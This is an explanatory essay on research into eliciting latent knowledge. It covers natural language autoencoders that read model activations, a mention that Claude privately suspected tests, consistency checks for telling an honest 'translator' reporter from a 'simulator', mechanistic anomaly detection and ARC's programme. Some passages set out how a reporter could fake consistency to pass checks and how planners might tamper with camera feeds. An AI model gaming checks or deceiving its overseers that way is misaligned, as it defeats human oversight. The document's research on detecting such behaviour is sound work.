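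Reporting a hidden motivation is a more relevant test than naming a country's currency. But an NLA's verbaliser starts as a copy of a language model, and if that model already had the motivation, the verbaliser could have reported it from its own weights. To rule this out, one could copy the verbaliser from the model before training in the motivation.

In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, NLA explanations showed signs 16% of the time that Claude suspected a test, although it never wrote this down. The rate was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and under 1% in real conversations. These results are also ambiguous, because Claude may have had these suspicions, or the verbaliser may have inferred from the text it recovered that the scenario was artificial. The researchers therefore corroborated their case studies with other methods, such as changing the prompt.

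NLAs also invent details about the text. For example, one explanation included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as a quote from a text that didn't contain it. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), such false claims didn't become less common with training. An investigator can check claims about the text against the original, but has no such record for claims about what the model inferred. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes instead of relying on single claims.

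*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) examines individual claims, including 1,517 from an NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B on ordinary web text. An auditor can test whether a claim matters to the reconstruction by editing the claim and seeing what changes. According to the paper, an edit that accidentally changes something else can make the claim look several times better grounded than it is. The check tests the link between a claim and an activation, so on ordinary web text it doesn't show whether the claim came from the model's inference or from the visible text.

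Swapping parts between NLAs gives some evidence that they mostly describe the text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports Anurin's finding that one model's reconstructor can use explanations written by another model's verbaliser. The swap erased the equivalent of roughly 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Like ARC's idea of connecting a reporter to a different predictor, the test relies on the reasoning that an explanation that depends on one model's private inferences should be less useful to another. But models that draw the same inferences from a text could also share explanations, so the test doesn't distinguish shared inferences from summaries of the text.

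Better evidence of translation comes from fine-tuned models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs trained for an original model to fine-tuned versions of it, without retraining the NLAs. They could recover the purpose of the fine-tuning before the model had generated any tokens. A simulator would have had very little information from which to infer that purpose, because the most informative positions came before the user's prompt, where there is little text to summarise, and the verbaliser hadn't gone through the same fine-tuning. The NLAs detected harmful effects of fine-tuning better than a method that used only the model's behaviour, but not better than the best existing methods for comparing models.

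That success is compatible with the failures on invented people. The purpose of a fine-tuning run may affect many activations in a similar way, while a person's favourite food is one fact among hundreds. The experiments also used different kinds of verbaliser.

Newer tests check for information that the text doesn't reveal. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether an NLA can report something the target recognises but can't express, identify when a misleading hint caused an error, and detect when the target internally represents an answer as made up. Each test can distinguish a verbaliser that reads the target's state from one that only judges the text. The paper also trains NLAs on several layers and positions and adds supervision to reduce unsupported claims.

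Anthropic used NLAs in its alignment audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release, but considers them too expensive for large-scale monitoring of a model in training. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why the company's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain a model's mechanisms fully to work that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read activations directly are needed more urgently. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The update doesn't test translation against simulation.

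### When a small model describes a larger one

Most verbalisers start as a copy of the target, so the two have nearly the same ontology and knowledge. The vault problem is harder because the strong predictor and the weak model are different networks. When Li and colleagues used LIT to train Ministral to describe Llama 3's activations, it scored between 0% and 20% on the common-knowledge questions, compared with 41% to 84% when Llama 3 described its own. Describing another network's activations was difficult even for facts the two models shared.

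Models from the same family are easier to connect. *VERS* (2026) starts with an NLA for Qwen3 1.7B and uses affine maps to apply it to larger Qwen3 models. The maps come from running the same text through both models. A steering direction that reduces expressions of doubt in the small model's reasoning also worked in every larger model tested, up to 235 billion parameters. But steering doesn't use the verbaliser, so its success shows only that the direction transferred.

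Reading the larger models was less successful. The experimenters mapped the larger models' activations into the small model's space, then had the unchanged NLA describe and reconstruct them. The reconstructions explained 33% to 39% of the variation in the activations, compared with 63% for the small model's own activations. The descriptions contained only a small signal specific to the larger model.

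Most of each explanation might therefore describe what the small model would have computed from the same text, which the maps learned to match. It might also describe inferences that both models make, since they probably agree on most text. *VERS* measured reconstruction and model-specific signal, but not which model's answer the explanation gives when the two disagree. To test that, an experimenter could fit the maps without problems that the larger model solves and the smaller one gets wrong, then check whether the explanations for those problems contain the correct answer or the smaller model's mistake.

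## Judging a mapping by its consistency and its mechanism

An investigator can also compare a reporter's answers with each other. Suppose two plans have nearly identical actions and footage, but the tampering is obvious in one and invisible in the other. If the reporter mentions tampering only in the obvious case, it is probably reporting what the weak model could notice. Christiano and colleagues also described a subtler pattern that can reveal a simulator even when nobody knows which thefts were hidden.

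### A correlation that gives the simulator away

This example uses different numbers from the earlier vault. A robber always tries to steal the diamond and usually succeeds in plain view of the camera. With an average plan, there is a 1% chance that the vault stops the robber and a 1% chance that the plan tampers with the camera so that the diamond appears safe whatever happens. The camera therefore shows a diamond about 2% of the time.

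Given the repeated memory reads behind the memory trick, the strong predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering. The weak model can detect these reads but classifies them as harmless, so its estimate stays at 1%. Both models still assign a 1% chance to the vault stopping the robber.

The translator outputs the strong predictor's probabilities, 49% for tampering and 1% for a safe diamond. The two events are independent in this example, so the chance of both is 0.49 × 0.01, or about 0.5%.

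The simulator's figures take three steps:

1. Given X, the weak model expects a diamond on camera with probability 1% + 1% − 0.01%, or about 2%.
2. If the camera does show a diamond, the weak model infers tampering with probability 1/1.99, or about 50%. It gives a safe diamond the same probability, and both together 0.01/1.99, or about 0.5%. If the camera shows an empty pedestal, it rules out both.
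3. The strong predictor forecasts a diamond on camera in about 50% of cases with X. Multiplying by 50% gives 25% for tampering, 25% for a safe diamond and 0.25% for both.

| Given X | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.25% | 6% |

(Christiano and colleagues give 0.5% as the simulator's figure for both. That is the figure from step 2, which applies only when the camera shows a diamond.)

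The simulator's answers are strongly anticorrelated because, in the weak model, either tampering or a successful defence is enough to explain a diamond on camera, so inferring tampering removes the reason to infer a successful defence. The anticorrelation would barely be visible if diamonds appeared on camera as rarely as the weak model predicts, but with X they appear 25 times as often.

Let w be the weak model's probability of a diamond on camera given X, and s the strong predictor's. Suppose the weak model treats tampering and a successful defence as independent, with probabilities t and d. The simulator's probability for both is then s × td/w, and the product of its two separate probabilities is (s × t/w) × (s × d/w). The ratio of the first to the second, w/s, gives the size of the effect. Here it is 2%/50%, so the simulator's probability for both events together is only 4% of what independence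 would imply.

In a real vault, the two events might not be independent, since a plan might leave time for only one of them. The translator's answers would then be negatively correlated too. But the simulator still adds its own negative correlation whenever the weak model underestimates the chance of a diamond on camera, and a positive one whenever it overestimates that chance. To run the check, an experimenter asks the reporter four yes-or-no questions about many plans: whether X holds, whether there was tampering, whether the diamond is safe and whether it looks safe. From the counts of the 16 possible combinations of answers, the experimenter can tell which correlation to look for and whether it is there.

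The check fails when the two models make the same forecast about what the camera will show. Suppose X raises the chance of tampering to 2% and lowers the chance of stopping the robber to zero. Both models then predict a diamond on camera 2% of the time. The simulator assigns a 1% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to stopping the robber, with no correlation between them, although every diamond on camera is fake.

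### Faking consistency

Christiano and colleagues hoped that consistency checks across many inputs would make honesty the easiest strategy for a reporter, because it answers about one input at a time and may have no information about which other inputs an investigator will check its answer against. They compared this to a result in complexity theory. A verifier who questions two provers separately can check far more claims than one who questions a single prover, because neither prover has access to the other's questions.

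They also worked out how a reporter could cheat:

1. Run the weak model's inference on the footage, as a plain simulator does.
2. Look for a property X of the current plan that would make the simulator's answers about two other variables correlated.
3. Shift the answers to cancel that correlation, without changing what they imply about the footage.
4. Repeat for enough properties to pass most checks.

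In the example, the cheating reporter could report a 29% chance of tampering, a 29% chance that the diamond is safe, and an 8.4% chance of both. These answers treat the two events as independent, since 0.29 × 0.29 ≈ 0.084. They also fit the footage, since the chance of at least one event is still about 50%. The reporter therefore passes the check, although the real chance that the diamond is safe is only 1%. A cheating reporter can look more consistent than a translator, because it can push correlations further in the direction that scores well on the check.

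Most of this work depends only on the weak model, which may be tiny compared with the strong predictor. The exception is checking whether the weak model over- or underestimates the chance of a diamond given X. The obvious way to check is to run the strong predictor on several plans with X, which could take more computation than translating.

A model of intermediate size avoids that computation. Christiano and colleagues imagined a weak model of size N, an intermediate model of size 2N and a strong predictor of size 10^12 × N. If computation grows in proportion to size, a thousand runs of the intermediate model take 2,000N units of computation, one 500-millionth of what the strong predictor takes to run once. The intermediate model only has to predict what the camera will show well enough to reveal which way the weak model is wrong, even if it doesn't understand the memory trick. So a penalty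 on computation wouldn't necessarily favour the translator.

If investigators always tested the same properties, a reporter wouldn't need the intermediate model either. It could use one bit per property to memorise the direction of the weak model's error. Investigators would do better to choose new properties for each test and keep the test out of training.

Christiano and colleagues suspected that some cheating strategy always exists. They reasoned that otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth, whereas people usually need further assumptions, such as a preference for simplicity, to choose between consistent stories. They called this argument far from watertight and thought some other check might still give translation a large speed advantage over cheating.

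### Reading probabilities from the weak model

When the weak model is a person, an investigator has to ask them how likely the camera is to show a diamond given X, and people are bad at such estimates. With a network, the investigator can average its forecasts over many plans with X, without looking at the weights.

The weak model's weights could help with estimating the chances of very rare events. If the weak model gives some outcome a one-in-a-million chance, it takes about a million samples to see it once. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on research at ARC, reports that methods using a network's internals can beat naive sampling here. If someone can find the variables involved, access to internals also matters for probabilities that the weak model never outputs, such as the chance of tampering given both X and a diamond on camera.

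Knowing w and s exactly strengthens the check, because the formula then gives the size of the expected correlation as well as its direction. With a human labeller, an investigator may know only the direction. Few honest reporters would match w/s across dozens of unrelated properties by chance. A best-effort simulator would show the same pattern, because reasoning harder from the footage doesn't change the weak model's assumption that X is harmless. The check is therefore useful for detecting this kind of simulator, which is hard to catch by comparing its answers with the weak model's.

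But the weak model's probabilities are a bad training target. The simplest consistency condition Christiano and colleagues considered required the reporter's answers to match conditional probabilities the labeller knows, such as the chance that a block stays where it was a moment ago. For X, this would require a 1% chance of tampering. The translator's 49% is further from 1% than the simulator's 25%, so training would favour the simulator. Reading the weak model's probabilities more precisely doesn't show which of them are right. Christiano and colleagues also said they wouldn't know how to turn even a perfect consistency check into a training method.

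### Why a reporter is consistent

Translators and simulators can both be consistent, but for different reasons. For example, people expect an object to fall when someone lets go of it. A good predictor must have some internal structure that produces this regularity, and the translator's answers follow it because they expose that structure. The simulator's answers follow it because the simulator searches for the story that best fits the footage, and in that story objects fall when released.

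By a *reason*, Christiano and colleagues meant roughly a way to verify that a reporter's answers are probably consistent. The least informative one is to run everything on many inputs and see. A better one might be that one neuron represents "diamond in the room at minute 10", another represents the same thing at minute 11, and a large weight connects them. This explains why a translator says that the diamond usually stays put. No such weight would explain a simulator's answers, which depend on the weak model's inference from the whole video. (A map that commutes with changes over time shows that two routes agree, but not why.)

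"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposed training a reporter together with a reason for its consistency, and preferring simpler reasons. A reporter that fakes consistency might do badly, because its reason would have to include how it calculates what the check expects. This was probably the approach that most excited the researchers in 2021, but they had no good account of what a reason is.

### Looking for an abnormal mechanism

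The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) developed the idea into a plan that needs no translation:

1. Collect plans for which the camera shows a diamond and nobody has tampered with anything.
2. Explain, in terms of the strong predictor's weights, why it forecasts a diamond on these plans.
3. For a new plan with a diamond in the forecast, check whether the same explanation applies.

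Suppose the explanation for a diamond's unchanging picture is that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same but the atoms change, so the explanation no longer applies. Christiano argued that it wouldn't apply even if the fake were a replica with every atom in the right place. A diamond normally stays the same because small disturbances don't rearrange its atoms, whereas the swap is a huge disturbance that happened to leave the same arrangement.

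More formally, let f(x) be some feature of the prediction for input x, such as the probability that the camera shows a diamond. For a new input x*, the question is how much of the difference between f(x*) and the average of f on the clean data comes from the mechanisms that normally make f vary. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, whereas this test looks for unusual calculations, which an ordinary-looking plan may produce and a strange plan may not.

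With two networks, this method requires much less of the weak model, which only has to recognise a diamond on camera and doesn't need a concept of the memory trick or even of theft. But someone has to guarantee that the first set of plans is clean, and the method raises an alarm rather than answering the weak model's question.

One test suggested by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses two sensors on a 100-by-100 Game of Life grid. In the training data, whenever the second sensor detects a live cell 200 steps after the first, a single glider (a small pattern that moves diagonally) has travelled from one to the other. The anomaly detector must flag cases where two separate gliders happen to hit the sensors 200 steps apart. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* uses a similar example to show how the reason for a correlation in a model's output could point to a hidden object. ARC expected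 ordinary training to solve these toy problems, since simulation has no obvious advantage in them, but thought solving them by anomaly detection alone would be hard.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, tried this approach on language models by training detectors on the models' internal features to flag test inputs that differed substantially from the training ones. Mallen and colleagues had earlier separated truthful from untruthful contexts very well in this way. In the 2025 study, detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues thought the methods might suit low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses would probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

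A former ARC researcher expects many false alarms. Suppose a robber attacks with a swarm of tiny robots, and the vault's AI stops them with a swarm of its own. The diamond is safe, but the clean data contains nothing like this. A detector that flags the memory trick as abnormal may flag this defence too, or even a defence against an unfamiliar type of drill.

ARC's proposed remedy starts from the fact that half-finished tampering often looks incoherent. If a plan fakes the feeds of two cameras, removing half its actions may leave one camera showing a diamond and the other an empty pedestal. Removing half of an honest plan may let the robber take the diamond, but the cameras will still agree. The former researcher pointed out that this fails when the robber is trying to fake both feeds and the AI is protecting both. Removing half the AI's actions then leaves one feed faked, so the honest plan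 looks like tampering. It is also unclear how to remove half of a plan to hire someone else to do the tampering.

### When nobody can tell two mechanisms apart

Anomaly detection also assumes that if two mechanisms differ, some efficient procedure can identify which one produced a given forecast. Christiano questioned this in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022), using an example from number theory.

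The *Fermat test* checks whether a number n is prime. It picks a random number a smaller than n, divides a^n by n, and passes n if the remainder is a. Every prime passes, and nearly all other numbers fail within a few tries. But a few, the *Carmichael numbers*, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 561 − 1 = 560. A prime meets the same condition because its only prime factor is itself.

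In the analogy, passing the test corresponds to the camera showing a diamond, a prime to the diamond being safe, and a Carmichael number to a faked camera feed. Suppose an AI searches for a number that passes the test and also has some property that is rare among primes but common among other numbers. The search may well return a Carmichael number, just as a search for plans that make the vault look secure may return a plan that fakes the camera feed.

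The Rabin–Miller test improves on the Fermat test by repeatedly halving the exponent and checking the remainders. Dividing 2^280 by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, but dividing 2^140 by 561 leaves 67. If 561 were prime, the second remainder could only be 1 or 560. However, there is no obvious way to derive the Rabin–Miller test from the Fermat test automatically, and mathematicians knew the Fermat test for many years before they found the better one. A network might similarly learn to predict the camera's images without learning anything that separates the two causes of a diamond in the picture.

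A commenter distinguished two versions of the assumption. In the weaker version, for each predictor, some efficient procedure exists for telling its mechanisms apart. In the stronger version, there is also an efficient way to find this procedure, given the predictor. An investigator with full access needs the stronger version.

For every pair of clearly different mechanisms Christiano knew of, there was a known procedure to distinguish them. He still gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of the assumption is both true and enough to rule out tampering. If the assumption is false, the investigator could read every weight in the strong predictor and still have no feasible way to compute whether the feed is fake. Rewarding honest answers wouldn't help, because training can't produce a reporter that computes something infeasible. Christiano didn't want to dismiss the problem by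 saying that such a predictor doesn't know whether the diamond is safe, because the system would still choose plans that tamper with cameras.

He suggested making sensors so robust that tampering with them is harder than guarding the diamond. He also suggested making accidental tampering nearly impossible, and then showing that any system that tampers on purpose must compute something that reveals the tampering.

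### ARC's work up to 2026

The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022) divided the plan into three problems: defining an explanation, finding explanations for what a model does, and checking whether an explanation accounts for a particular case. Christiano thought the second was the most likely to make the plan fail.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a move to a narrower goal of learning about a network's outputs more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. The new methods are meant to be *mechanistic*, meaning that they never assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) illustrates this with whole numbers up to 2^30. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number,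 and the task is to estimate the average score. If 520 of 1,000 checked numbers score +1 and the other 480 score −1, a sampling estimate is 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimate might assume that +1 and −1 are equally likely and that the scores are unrelated to each other, and adjust only for the numbers checked, which gives 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004.

This rule matters for reporters because a simulator and a translator can agree on everything anyone has checked. So far, though, ARC's best results are for simple networks with random weights, where its algorithm estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling. Trained networks have structure that such estimates miss, and ARC doesn't yet fully understand how to account for it in even one non-trivial case. ARC plans to record structure as training creates it, partly because obfuscation could make a finished network unreadable.

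Mechanistic anomaly detection has become an optional part of the programme. The Alignment Research Center says that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it is mostly on hold while researchers study why models perform well.

Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, wrote in *Returning to ARC* that the programme rests on two bets. He thinks the first, that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, is very likely right. He gives less than even odds to the second, that explaining what a network has learned isn't much harder than training the network. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%.

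Recent interpretability results are relevant to the second bet. The Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire estimated that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL had one main meaning. In 2023 he had managed to interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that it will be hard to guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does, since it may play a different role in combination with others. If an account leaves out a role, that role could be the one an anomaly detector needs to find.

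### Extending a concept past the easy cases

Three critics have argued that no automatic method could solve ontology identification from a limited set of labelled examples. They start by requiring that a reporter trained on correctly labelled easy cases never answer "yes" when the truth is "no", and that it correctly answer "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. The method can rely on the predictor computing something from which a simple function could get such answers.

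A method that meets these requirements can be applied repeatedly. Each new "yes" is certain to be right, so it can join the easy set. Researchers then train another predictor on different data, find another reporter, and enlarge the set again. If a suitable predictor can always be found, the process can stop only when the reporters together answer every case correctly. (The critics didn't prove that it would get that far.)

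The critics found this implausible, because deciding how far a concept extends can depend on what people value. In one example, a surgical robot turns a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog's organs work perfectly, but it can't digest any food on Earth and will starve. A mirror-image diamond is still as good as the original. A reporter asked "is the dog healthy?" and "is the diamond in the vault?" would therefore have to treat the same change differently, and it couldn't learn how from the easy cases. Stopping before such cases also requires knowing which changes matter. The critics concluded that no method could meet both requirements from a finite, narrow dataset, though they had no formal proof.

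One commenter objected that a reporter can answer "ambiguous" about the strange cases, because a planner only needs some plans that are clearly safe. Another argued that the result comes from assuming that a suitable predictor always exists, which was doubtful from the start if the full set includes cases where the question has no clear meaning. This commenter added that ARC had excluded such cases anyway. A third thought that the process might stop at a large set of clear cases that people can't label themselves, which would be enough for the vault.

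The argument is weaker for two networks. It assumes the labelled examples are the only source of information about the concept, but an investigator with full access also has the weak model's weights. These may show how the weak model would classify a situation that none of the examples cover. They may not help with the mirror-image dog, since a network trained on ordinary dogs may have no consistent way to classify one that can't digest food. The guarantee that every "yes" is right also requires error-free training labels, which a weak model is unlikely to supply.

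### Reducing one model to the other

*Can ELK be brute forced*, a post from May 2026, asks whether unlimited computing power would make a trained reporter unnecessary. Physicists can show that general relativity gives nearly the same results as Newton's mechanics under ordinary conditions, and doing so reveals what Newton's terms correspond to in the newer theory. Philosophers call this *intertheoretic reduction*. The proposal is to write down the human model of physics formally, then get the translation from a proof that the predictor's model reduces to the human one under normal conditions.

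The post lists three possible obstacles. The predictor might mix high-level and low-level variables, use several models of physics at once, or rely on rules of thumb instead of laws. In the last case, the predictor wouldn't know the consequences of the laws by ARC's working definition, so there would be less to translate.

The former ARC researcher raised a similar difficulty about matching a fast AI system to a slow, trusted one. A neural network that plays chess very well often picks the same moves as an exhaustive search through all possible games. The researcher couldn't imagine matching the network's activations to parts of that search. So two systems can agree on most answers even if their parts don't correspond.

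With two networks, the first step is partly done because the weak model is a precise mathematical object, though someone still has to extract a theory from its weights. The second step is harder because more than one reduction may work under normal conditions. The weak model's "diamond in the room" could correspond to carbon atoms on the pedestal or to whatever makes the camera show a diamond. Both choices reproduce the weak model's predictions when the camera shows what is actually in the room.

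The post argues that if several reductions were equally good, human physics wouldn't be grounded in anything. This is reasonable for people, who have touched diamonds as well as seen pictures of them, but both reductions could be equally good for a small network that has seen only accurate footage.
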